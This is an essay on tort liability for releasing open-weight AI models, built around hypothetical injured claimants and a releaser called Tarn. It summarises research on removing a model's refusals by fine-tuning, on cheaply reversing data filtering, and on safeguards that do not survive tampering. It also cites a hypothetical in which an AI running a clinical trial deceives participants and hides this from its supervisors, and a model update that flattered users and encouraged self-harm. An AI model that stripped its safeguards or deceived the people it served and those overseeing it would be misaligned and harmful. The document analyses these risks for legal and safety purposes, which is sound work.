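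Ruth's expert probably can't produce anything similar, because a criminal could alter the safer copy too. Product liability's focus on the customer is also a problem for her. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), people injured in the Oklahoma City bombing sued the makers of the fertiliser in the bomb. Their defect claim failed because the fertiliser was no less safe than a farmer would expect. Tarn's model was likewise as safe as its users expected.

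Claimants can often add a negligence claim, which also covers testing and the decision to publish, but Ramakrishnan warns that the two claims are hard to keep apart. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeal court held that a jury could not find both that a car's design was sound and that its designer was negligent. Confusion about a model's "design" could therefore defeat a good negligence claim too.

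### Testing the model, and a hostile version of it

Tarn can't choose sensible precautions until it has tested what its model does. It could have tested for a case like Felix's simply by asking the model thousands of ordinary questions about cleaning products and medicines and counting the dangerous answers. If it had found a problem, it could have trained the model to warn people, and the copy Felix downloaded would have included that training.

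In a case like Ruth's, criminals will use an altered version of the model, so testing only the released version is not enough. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to build the altered version itself before releasing its gpt-oss models that year. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but not the means to train such a model from scratch. They removed nearly all of the larger model's refusals without reducing its abilities, then trained it further to make it as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking.

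The biology version improved considerably, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It still scored lower than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on three of OpenAI's four internal tests, and one point higher on the fourth. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model.

OpenAI trained the hacking version on 264 puzzles from security competitions, but it hardly improved. Its score on harder puzzles stayed within the margin of error, and it failed every attack on a simulated network unless the testers gave it hints.

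A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the hostile versions did not reach it. OpenAI then published the weights.

A record like this would be very useful to a defendant, but few releasers seem able to produce one. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release, though most of their examples date from 2025.

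A claimant's lawyer could still object that OpenAI designed the test, set the threshold and decided that the model had passed. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their software tools simple, so a real attacker might do better. The results also went out of date quickly. After AISI's 2026 tests on simulated networks, a laboratory releasing a model now could not rely on OpenAI's 2025 findings on hacking.

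### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Users can easily remove a model's refusals because the knowledge that the refusals withhold stays in the weights. A releaser could filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. A program searched the training documents for suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". In the strictest version, the researchers removed every document with two or more such terms, about 8% of the main collection. In a milder version, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back.

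The filtered models had much less knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge through fine-tuning. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

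Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training, or about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, which would cost roughly $11,500 at $4 per chip-hour. A leading model trains on far more text, but filtering should still be a small part of its training cost.

Later work suggests that developers could filter even more effectively by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of about 30. Filtering also had a larger effect on larger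 models.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by actively suppressing medical knowledge during training. Restoring that knowledge took over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone.

These multiples are large, but they apply to a very low starting cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of specialised biology models. This made the models worse at predicting how mutations affect viruses, but fine-tuning restored the lost ability for at most $80. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, so even a twentyfold increase would keep the cost below $2,000.

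Both groups add that the attacker needs suitable data, which may be the bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that an earlier team spent over $200,000 on the harmless biology datasets and tests used in such research, and dangerous material would be harder to collect. An attacker also needs to know how to fine-tune a model. Filtering therefore hinders an impulsive amateur more than it hinders a well-funded group.

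A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. No combination of defences tested in *Deep Ignorance* held up when the model was both fine-tuned and given documents that contained the answers. Partial filtering may also achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's training and saw no substantial effect.

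None of this helps Ruth much. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can remove abilities closely tied to useful ones, as hacking is to cyber defence. A model must be able to recognise insecure code to repair it. Filtering could even make things worse for Felix and Dana, because a model trained on less material about chemicals and drugs may give worse advice about them. Filtering is a precaution against weapons, and a court should expect it mainly where the feared harm depends on specialised knowledge that few ordinary users need.

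### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

Researchers have also tried to make safeguards hard to remove after training. The developers of these methods often report that the safeguards withstand thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers attack them, the best last for several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues, and more resistant methods tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Ruth cannot blame Tarn for leaving out a durable safeguard, because nobody has built one yet.

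A complaint against the releaser is more promising when an innocent change disables a safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary encyclopaedia text, much as a company might adapt a model to its own documents. One of the leading safeguards added after training quickly stopped working, while filtering remained as effective as before. If Medley had adapted Tarn's original model in good faith and accidentally removed its protections, Dana could argue that Tarn should have tested for this or at least warned Medley.

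### Releasing in stages, or holding something back

Tarn could also have offered the model through an API for a few months before publishing the weights. This would have given it a chance to hear about dangerous cleaning advice while it could still correct every copy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn the larger gpt-oss model in the same way, because people were downloading its weights more than three million times a month.

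For Ruth, a delay is valuable because it gives defenders time to prepare. Ramakrishnan describes how Anthropic gave one powerful model first to organisations that look after critical infrastructure. Suppose a three-month delay would have cost Tarn $3 million but let software companies repair enough flaws to cut the chance of a $2 billion attack from 3% to 2.7%. The delay would have been worth 0.003 × $2 billion, or $6 million, which is more than it cost, so skipping it was careless. Tarn would reply that hospitals with old equipment don't install repairs in three months, and it might be right.

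A delay only postpones the loss of control. Researchers have looked for ways to let people run a model without giving them all of it, but none is ready for large models. A developer can keep some of a model's layers on its own server, but this slows the model down, and attackers have reconstructed small missing parts. Encryption works only for models with up to tens of millions of parameters, a tiny fraction of a leading model's size.

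Maiwald and colleagues mention a more promising method, which confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training. The developer can then delete that part from the public version and keep the full model for trusted users. Developers can also release a model but withhold related material. O'Brien and colleagues published their models but not the documents they had filtered out, and OpenAI did not release its hostile versions of gpt-oss.

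Documentation and a separate safety filter cost little. The filter won't stop a criminal, who can switch it off, but Medley had good reason to leave it on. Tarn could have published its test results, named the subjects on which the model was unreliable and recommended a filter for medical products. Under the *Restatement* on product liability, however, a manufacturer that could reasonably have made a product's design safer must normally do so, even if it warned people of the danger.

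### What the release adds to existing dangers

Marginal risk is the harm that a release makes possible beyond what people can already do with existing tools. It was central to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well, so Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release added little risk.

In a negligence case, marginal risk affects P, the probability of harm in Hand's formula. The first open model able to attack a network might add $40 million of expected loss. An equally capable model released six months later might add only $2 million, by raising the chance of a $2 billion attack from 3% to 3.1%. Releasing a model with this capability could therefore be negligent at first but reasonable six months later.

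Releasers can easily overuse this argument. If Tarn's model adds little danger because several others are just as good, it also adds little benefit. Tarn can't weigh the benefits of all open models to researchers and small businesses against only the extra risk from its own model.

The two sides will also dispute what is already available. Closed models should count only to the extent that criminals can actually use them. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse, as a stand-in for what an attacker might get by tricking the real o3. That choice favors the releaser. But the comparison was also strict in one way, because OpenAI trained only its own model to be dangerous and tested the other open models largely as they were. A model that only matches its rivals on tests may still help many more criminals if it runs on a laptop.

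Small increases in risk also add up. If twenty releases each raise the chance of an attack by 0.1 percentage points, together they raise it by two points, though each developer adds no more than $2 million of expected loss. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. Negligence law is poorly suited to this problem because courts judge one defendant's conduct at a time.

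Marginal risk also matters for causation, but it is measured at a later date. A court judges Tarn's care by the circumstances on the day Tarn published. For causation, the court considers what would have happened without Tarn's release on the day of the attack, when there may have been ten equivalent models. Tarn could therefore escape liability for a careless release because the criminal waited a year before attacking.

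*Dillon v. Twin State Gas* (1932) gives Tarn some support. A boy lost his balance on a New Hampshire bridge, grabbed an electric wire and was electrocuted. The court held that if he would probably have fallen to his death anyway, the power company owed nothing for his death, though it might still owe something for any suffering from the shock. But the boy was already falling, whereas Tarn would have to convince a jury that this criminal would have found another model, made it work and attacked the same hospital. That is plausible if a substitute was easy to get and use, and much less so if it needed expensive hardware or expert fine-tuning.

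Ruth must also show that leaving out a precaution caused her injury, which is harder the less effective the precaution is. If the attacker could have undone a safeguard for $100, Tarn will argue that it would have made no difference. This gives Ruth another reason to rely on API access as the precaution Tarn should have taken, since the attacker could not simply have removed it.

### A laboratory and a volunteer

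A court could reasonably expect a large laboratory to test its model on ordinary questions and correct the problems it finds. The laboratory should also pay skilled people, preferably including outsiders, to make a hostile version and measure how much more it offers attackers than what is already available. Filtering out material useful for biological and chemical weapons, and holding a trial period for any model clearly ahead of other open ones, also seem small enough burdens to expect. If the hostile version is a substantial advance for attackers and no safeguard will hold, reasonable care may mean not publishing the weights.

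Negligence law generally disregards a defendant's wealth, so Tarn probably can't excuse a lack of testing by arguing that it is much smaller than OpenAI. A company that can afford to train a leading model will struggle to persuade a jury that it could not afford to test it. Tarn can save money by using published tests or sharing the work with a government institute.

The general rule of reasonable care applies to volunteers too, and inexperience is not an excuse. In *Nettleship v. Weston* (1971), an English court held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one. But what is reasonable depends on the risk. Someone who posts a small adapter that improves a model's Finnish should describe it honestly, test it and take it down if people report a serious problem, but no sensible court would require them to study whether it could help someone make biological weapons.

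Joost is a volunteer too, but he could have kept his altered version on his own computer. That would have been almost no burden to him, so he has a weaker excuse than Tarn, even though he has much less money.

### Can an industry standard settle the matter?

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that voluntary standards already matter in American courts, because a judge or jury can use them as evidence of reasonable practice. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US government's standards agency. A laboratory could show a jury that it had followed the framework, and would have to explain why if it had not.

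Following common practice is not a complete defence, though. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed the weather reports and lost their coal barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Learned Hand, who set out his formula fifteen years later, held the owner responsible because a radio was cheap and the danger was great. Similarly, even if most laboratories publish weights without testing a hostile version, a laboratory that skips the test can be found negligent if a jury thinks the test was worth its cost.

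Following its own safety framework helps a company's defence less, since the company wrote the framework. Courts commonly admit a breach of internal rules as evidence of carelessness, but do not treat it as decisive. Most juries would count it heavily against a laboratory if it published a model that its tests showed had crossed the laboratory's own safety threshold.

Written procedures can also become a substitute for thinking. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where officials followed formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge". Kierans and colleagues prefer aviation's approach, in which developers must document software throughout its life and outsiders check the work.

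The immediate obstacle for open models is the lack of an agreed way to test them. Casper and colleagues found no standard procedure for measuring how a model behaves after tampering, and warn that developers may add superficial safeguards that pass weak tests. A useful standard could specify how much money and skill a laboratory must put into attacking its own model, and require it to keep a record of the results and its reasons for releasing the model. It could not set a lasting pass mark based on marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to that from models already available for download, because those models change every few months.

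## Does liability make developers invest more in safety?

A company may have no financial reason to take a precaution even when it is cheap and effective. Suppose Tarn could spend $2 million on extra testing and retraining to cut the chance of a $500 million accident from 2% to 1%. The expected harm would fall from $10 million to $5 million, so the precaution is well worth taking by Hand's formula.

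Spending $2 million on the precaution saves Tarn $5 million if it has to compensate victims in full, but nothing if an effective disclaimer leaves the whole loss with them. Some managers would pay for the precaution anyway, out of conscience or fear of bad publicity, but they would have to defend the expense to investors and compete with companies that skipped it.

No licence can take away Ruth's claim, so no real disclaimer is this effective. But a claim that she can't prove, or that Tarn can't pay, affects Tarn's decision about how much to invest in safety in the same way as a fully effective disclaimer would.

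### Care and activity

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980), the standard economic comparison of the two rules, separates how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. A driver's care includes speed and attention, while the driver's activity level is the number of miles driven.

In simplified form, let a be the amount of activity and B(a) the benefit from it. Let c be the spending on care for each unit of activity, and h(c) the expected harm per unit, which falls as care rises. Society does best when this is as large as possible:

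B(a) − a × [c + h(c)]

Under strict liability, the injurer pays for both the care and the harm, so the injurer's profit equals social welfare. Under negligence, an injurer who takes the required care, c\*, owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. That injurer chooses the level of activity, a, that maximises B(a) − a × c\*, which is the benefit of the activity minus the cost of care and leaves out the remaining harm. Drivers then drive carefully but too much, and may go out "on a mere whim".

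Tarn's activity level is how many models it publishes, if any, and how capable they are. If courts look only at how it tests and trains them, negligence law gives it no reason to consider the risk that remains after it has done both carefully. But a court can also treat the decision to release a model as careless, as Ramakrishnan argues.

When a business causes the harm, strict liability controls activity through prices. Taxi drivers who have to compensate injured pedestrians raise their fares, and people take fewer taxis. A company that charges for access to a model could also raise its prices, and charge more for risky uses. Tarn has no price to raise and doesn't know who its riskiest users are. Strict liability could lead Tarn not to publish the model, or to offer it as a paid service instead, but it could not make people who download the model use it a little less.

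Victims can often reduce a risk too. Felix could have checked the recipe, or not asked a language model about chemicals. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can lead both sides to choose the right level of activity, because each would have to bear the entire loss.

Shavell's model leaves out several things that matter for open release. He assumed that the legal system costs nothing to run, and he set aside limits on liability that come from problems of causation. He also assumed that injurers can pay for the harm they cause and that they receive the benefits of their own activity.

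### Do users reward a safer model?

Companies sometimes invest in safety without the threat of liability, because customers avoid dangerous products. In Shavell's example of food poisoning, liability is unnecessary if diners know how risky each restaurant is, because the clean ones attract more customers. But if diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene raises its costs without attracting more customers.

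Choosing an open model is more like the second situation. A developer can easily look up how well a model writes code, but it is harder to learn how often it recommends a dangerous mixture of chemicals. Some users also prefer fewer safeguards. Joost removed the refusals because they annoyed him, and version 2 of Stable Diffusion was unpopular after Stability AI filtered sexual material out of its training data. Competition for users can therefore push a releaser towards less safety.

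Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, doubted that product liability is worth its cost for many widely sold products. They argued that customers and regulators already make the manufacturers careful, and that health insurance and public programmes already pay for many injuries. The two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar that reaches a victim.

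Their doubts concern injuries to customers, and they thought the case for liability was stronger when a company injures strangers. A pizza parlour loses business if its food makes people ill, but probably not if its delivery vans hit pedestrians. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after the Exxon Valdez oil spill.

Ruth is like the pedestrian, because none of Tarn's users will leave over a criminal's attack on her hospital. By the same reasoning, the case for liability is strongest for her, although her claim is the hardest to prove. Dana's position is less clear. If her injury loses Medley customers, Medley has a reason to look for a safer model next time, but Tarn loses no revenue if Medley switches.

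### When the harm is larger than the company

Now suppose Tarn has only $150 million in assets. A $500 million accident would bankrupt it, but it can't lose more than it has.

Under strict liability, its expected cost is 2% of $150 million, or $3 million, without the precaution and $1.5 million with it. Spending $2 million to save $1.5 million makes no financial sense. Under negligence, Tarn owes nothing if it takes the precaution, so being careless costs it the full $3 million. It therefore spends the $2 million. The difference between the rules depends on how much Tarn owns:

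| Tarn's assets | Saving from the $2m precaution under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $500m | $5m | $10m |
| $150m | $1.5m | $3m |
| $80m | $0.8m | $1.6m |

Under strict liability, the precaution is worth buying only if Tarn has more than $200 million; under negligence, the threshold is $100 million. Neither rule gives much financial incentive to Joost, who has no assets to lose.

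Ramakrishnan uses this problem as an argument against strict liability for AI catastrophes. He imagines a developer worth $5 billion whose model might cause $200 billion of damage, and gives it a choice of three safety programmes:

| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm | Developer's expected bill under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2bn | $50m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1bn | $25m |
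| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $5m |

The comprehensive programme would be better for society because its total cost, including expected harm, is $400 million, compared with more than $2 billion for the basic one. Under strict liability, the developer still chooses the basic programme because that is where it expects to pay the least, at $10 million for the programme plus $50 million in expected liability.

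Ramakrishnan argues that negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the two better programmes. His figures support this for the advanced programme. If a court would accept it as reasonable care, the developer pays $50 million and avoids liability, rather than paying $60 million under the basic programme. But if the court demands the comprehensive programme, that programme costs $200 million and the basic one still costs $60 million, so a company that thought only about money would choose the basic one. When a defendant can't pay for the harm, a demanding standard may produce less safety than a moderate one.

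Executives also think about their jobs and reputations, which may make them more careful than these sums suggest. Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, but not under strict liability, a company's lawyers can tell its managers that good testing might save the company after a disaster.

He also warns that after an accident, a developer facing a judgment that would bankrupt it has little left to lose, so it might rush out a riskier and more profitable model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

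### Benefits that go to other people

Suppose instead that Tarn can pay any judgment. It has taken the $2 million precaution and, after that cost, expects to gain $3 million from publishing the model, perhaps because some users will later buy its support services. The remaining expected harm is $5 million. Researchers, small businesses and hobbyists would gain $20 million from using the model for free.

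If Tarn publishes the weights, it gains $3 million, others gain $20 million and the expected harm is $5 million, for a net benefit of $18 million. Under strict liability, Tarn would expect to pay $5 million in damages, more than its own gain, so it doesn't publish. Under negligence, it owes nothing because it has taken reasonable care, so it publishes.

If an equally good model is already free to download, the public gains nothing from the same release, and it costs society $2 million. Strict liability prevents this release, while negligence permits it if the court examines only Tarn's precautions. A court that applied Hand's formula to the decision to publish could still find Tarn careless.

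The better rule therefore depends on how much of the benefit goes to people other than the releaser. An open release usually benefits other people more than a paid service does, because the releaser gives away what it could have charged for.

Strict liability could also affect which users a company serves. Ramakrishnan thinks a chatbot for the public is probably more likely to lead to lawsuits than an equally profitable service for businesses, because some members of the public have mental health problems. A company that had to pay for every injury its chatbot caused might choose not to serve the public, even if the chatbot did far more good than harm.

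*The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) proposed combining strict liability with subsidies for activities that benefit others. In the example, any subsidy above $2 million would persuade Tarn to publish. The government would have to know that the public gains $20 million in one case and nothing in the other. A court would need the same information to judge the release under negligence, but it has the advantage of deciding about one model after seeing the evidence.

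### When downloads are harder to trace

A developer choosing how to release a model also considers how often victims will be able to prove their claims. Suppose that offering the model through a logged API causes $5 million of expected harm, and that victims can trace 90% of it to the developer. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $4.5 million. Publishing the weights causes $10 million of expected harm, but victims can trace only 30% of it, so the developer expects to pay $3 million. Publishing therefore saves the developer $1.5 million even though it causes twice as much harm. With these percentages, publishing remains cheaper for the developer until it causes three times as much harm as the API.

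Nobody has measured the real percentages, and they will differ between kinds of harm. The incentive to publish comes mainly from misuse by criminals, because someone in Felix's position can usually prove which model he used.

A negligence rule improves Tarn's incentives if courts would regard offering the API as careful and publishing as careless. Tarn then pays nothing if it chooses the API and expects to pay $3 million if it publishes. That is less than the $5 million of harm that publishing adds, so Tarn still ignores some of the danger, but it no longer saves money by choosing the riskier option.

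In theory, a court could correct for untraced harm by multiplying the damages. If victims win compensation for 30% of the harm, multiplying each award by 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, would make the developer pay $10 million on average. The multiplier would have to vary with the type of injury, since applying it to Felix would make Tarn overpay. However, American courts normally award extra damages to punish bad conduct, and the difficulty of tracing other people's injuries does not justify punishing a careful defendant.

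### Weil's case for strict liability and punitive damages

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, treats AI risk much as economists treat pollution, arguing that the law should make developers pay the costs they impose on strangers. A government can tax carbon dioxide because each ton does roughly the same damage, but it can't easily tax AI research the same way because nobody knows how much risk each decision adds. Weil prefers liability because when an AI system hurts someone, a court can often identify the system and its developer.

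He favours strict liability partly because courts would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a difficult technical field. Strict liability would also encourage companies to invent new precautions. Negligence normally requires only known precautions, so Tarn can defend itself by pointing out that nobody has built safeguards that survive fine-tuning. If Tarn had to pay for the resulting harm anyway, it would have a reason to fund research into such safeguards, or to keep its weights private until the research succeeded. Ramakrishnan's objections don't remove this advantage over negligence.

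Ordinary damages can't make a company pay for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it. As Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* puts it, such a company "has no further reason to care" whether the harm grows even larger. Weil therefore wants courts to add punitive damages in near misses, where an AI system causes a smaller injury in a way that suggests it could have caused a disaster.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It struggles to find volunteers, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Divided among the hundred participants, this gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages, in addition to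 $100,000 in compensation.

Tarn would pay the $2 billion only if a near miss happened and led to a successful claim. If the chance of that was 5% when it released the system, the expected payment was $100 million. To make the company consider the whole risk in advance, the court would have to award $40 billion, which might also bankrupt it. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if such near misses are unlikely, and that measures which prevent small accidents may do little to prevent large ones.

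American law also limits punitive damages. Courts generally require malice or recklessness before they award them, and are wary of awards far larger than the victim's loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional. Weil's example uses a multiple of 200. He argues that state courts or legislatures could change the recklessness rule, but they can't set aside a constitutional limit.

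Someone would also have to estimate the 0.2%. Weil replies that a regulator faces the same difficulty and has to make its estimate before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury at least knows how one system failed. The comparison is fair, but a small error in the estimate can change the award a great deal. If the true chance was 0.02% rather than 0.2%, the award would be ten times too high.

Punitive damages would be hardest to apply to open models used by criminals. A minor attack on one hospital may be a warning about a much larger attack on many, but only if investigators can identify the attacker's model. Even Weil thinks some consequences of open release are beyond tort law. In his example, Chinese laboratories learn from Meta's Llama 4 and catch up, which leads OpenAI to rush out a harmful system. Nobody could plausibly hold Meta liable for that, so he accepts that some direct regulation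 of open release may be necessary.

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule because it accounts for insolvency and public benefits better than strict liability does. He and Weil disagree less about clear malfunctions, because letting a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction comes close to strict liability in practice. The rules differ more when a model works as intended and someone misuses it, as in Ruth's case.

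### Tests that a company would rather not run

Liability can also discourage a company from learning about the dangers of its own product. Suppose Tarn is deciding whether to test how well its model could attack a hospital. If the test finds a danger and Tarn publishes the model anyway, Ruth's lawyers can use the result to show that Tarn knew about it. The result may also help them prove causation and win punitive damages. Ramakrishnan fears that some developers will choose not to run such tests or investigate incidents.

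He thinks strict liability would worsen part of this problem. Under strict liability, a developer can't defend itself by showing that it was careful, so evidence that its model caused harm is more damaging to it. Under negligence, the developer can use its tests in its defence, although evidence that it knew of a danger can also prove that it was careless. Manufacturers of cars and chemicals face a similar temptation, but regulators can require them to test for dangers and report them. AI developers have had far fewer such duties.

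Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic and argue that good records reduce a careful developer's liability. They cite Decker and Rauhut, whose research on the nuclear industry involved judges, lawyers and insurers. It found that evidence of good management can reduce an operator's exposure to claims and make insurance and finance easier to obtain.

Both arguments can be right, because test records help a laboratory that tested its model properly and acted on the results but hurt one that found a serious problem and ignored it. Before testing, a laboratory doesn't know what it will find, so it has to weigh both possibilities. It has more reason to test if courts treat a failure to test as careless in itself.

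Anyone can test openly released weights, so Tarn can't conceal its model's tendencies from Felix's expert or a government institute by refusing to test the model itself. But by not testing before publication, when the knowledge would be most useful, Tarn can still avoid creating evidence of what it knew. Open release also leaves it without the logs it would have from running a closed model, which might later reveal problems it would prefer not to investigate.

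Lawsuits can also reveal how companies behave. Adam Raine's family alleges in its lawsuit over his death that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week. A negligence claim gives the family a strong reason to look for such evidence. Under strict liability, they could win without it, so some legal scholars think negligence claims reveal more about companies' conduct. Ramakrishnan doubts that the difference is large, because claimants would still want the evidence to obtain punitive damages.

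He suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate their products or employ independent evaluators. He doesn't think this would be enough, and concludes that government officials or independent experts need the power to check those products. That conclusion is especially persuasive for open models, because a check before publication may be the last chance to prevent the release.

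### Insurance

Insurance could solve some of these problems. An insurer may be able to pay a $500 million claim when Tarn can't, and it can refuse cover or charge more if Tarn's testing is poor. Weil would require developers to buy more insurance as their models' dangerous abilities increase. A developer that could neither buy enough cover nor persuade its investors to provide the money could not release its model. An open model would therefore face an independent check before it was uploaded.

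Insurers were not ready for such a rule in 2026. In January, Verisk, which drafts standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims over generative AI from general liability insurance. One of them applies only to claims about a business's products. Munich Re and some other insurers sell separate cover for AI that performs badly, but insuring a business against its software's errors is very different from insuring a releaser against everything strangers might do with its model.

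Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that the availability of insurance should help determine what liability is reasonable. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would allow liability without fault in some cases, depending on what risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. He excludes financial advice because a market crash causes losses for many people at once, and an insurer can't spread such losses.

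Open models can present a similar problem for insurers. A dangerous answer about cleaning a water tank might injure a few people, and an insurer can eventually learn how often that happens. But if every copy of a model has the same hacking ability, criminals might use it against hundreds of hospitals in the same month. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) describes possible disasters too large for any insurer to absorb.

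An insurer has less influence over an open release than over a hosted model. It can require the operator of an API to monitor users, and refuse to renew the policy if the monitoring is poor. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the insurer can't reduce the risk by demanding better monitoring, and ending the policy doesn't remove any copies. The insurer would have to set its price without knowing how people will change or use the model in later years.

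Even weak claims cost money to defend. Volokh warns in *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, a Volokh Conspiracy article about chatbots that defame people, that AI companies may be unable to buy liability insurance. The richest could pay claims themselves, but their smaller competitors might leave the market. He takes this concern seriously but notes that courts have allowed similar claims against many other industries. A releaser with little revenue is particularly exposed, since one successful defence might cost more than the model has ever earned.

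The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear operators to buy insurance and limits their liability for accidents, which is one way to deal with losses that insurers can't cover. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a similar limit could reward AI developers that meet strict safety standards. Weil opposes the idea because engineers know how to run nuclear plants safely, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe.

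A cap on liability affects incentives in the same way as a shortage of assets. If the law capped Tarn's liability at $150 million, the $2 million precaution would again save Tarn only $1.5 million in expected liability under strict liability. A cap is therefore safer if it applies only when Tarn proves that it took specified precautions.

### What happened in other industries

Polinsky and Shavell reviewed studies of three industries in which product liability increased sharply, and found no measurable improvement in safety.

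Manufacturers of small aircraft spent about $24 million on claims and legal defence in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. The fatal accident rate had been falling for years, but fell more slowly under strict liability. A later study concluded that liability had increased accidents, because it reduced sales of new aircraft and left people flying older, more dangerous ones.

Graham compared liability with deaths on American roads from 1950 to 1988 and found that liability had no detectable effect on deaths. He also examined five car safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank. In each case, he concluded that pressure from regulators and concern about reputation would eventually have produced the improvement without liability, although lawsuits may have sped it up.

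The third study concerned a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. Lawsuits against its manufacturers rose from an average of two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987, but the vaccine stayed essentially the same.

Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that this is a small body of evidence, and that customers and regulators may watch these industries unusually closely. Open-weight models have no equivalent of the aviation authority, and the people they harm may have no dealings with the developer. The studies therefore don't show that liability wouldn't make open models safer. The finding about older aircraft may apply better to open models. If liability made Tarn stop publishing improved versions, people could keep using the old one, which they already have.

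Research on innovation gives more mixed evidence. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared American manufacturing firms' liability costs with their research spending. Higher liability costs were associated with more research and more new products when those costs were low or moderate, but the effect reversed when they were very high. At the average level, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. The link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing methods, as one would expect if firms were trying to avoid defective designs.

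Software companies have faced relatively little product liability, so this study suggests that a moderate amount might increase their research. However, the firms studied sold their products and could recover the cost through higher prices. A company that gives its model away may find it cheaper to stop releasing models than to spend more on research. The study also measured research in general, much of it unrelated to safety. Its comparison of firms with different liability costs may also reflect other differences between them.

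The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* argues that courts may worry more about unfamiliar risks than about equally serious familiar ones. If so, liability could discourage new products that are safer overall, such as a medical model that makes strange mistakes but fewer of them than a tired doctor.

Galasso and Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, studied medical device patenting in American states that limited what patients could recover from doctors and hospitals for pain and suffering. They compared the change in patenting after these limits with the change in states that kept their rules. The limits reduced patenting by roughly 14% on average, and most in fields where patients sued most often. This is probably because doctors who worry about lawsuits want devices that make mistakes less likely, so weaker liability reduces demand for them.

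This result applies more to Medley than to Tarn. If Medley has to pay for Dana's injury, it has a reason to buy better safety filters and look for a safer model. Companies that sell filters can earn money by meeting that demand. Tarn gets no payment when Medley chooses its model, so the effect on Tarn would be weaker unless it sells support or hosting. Patents are also an imperfect measure for open models, whose developers often publish their methods instead of patenting them.

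A second study, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022), is closer to Tarn's situation. It examined what happened after patients sued the suppliers of materials used in medical implants. One supplier, DuPont, had provided only a few cents' worth of Teflon for each of Vitek's jaw implants. DuPont defeated the claims, but the litigation cost it far more than it had earned from those sales. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants or restricted their sales.

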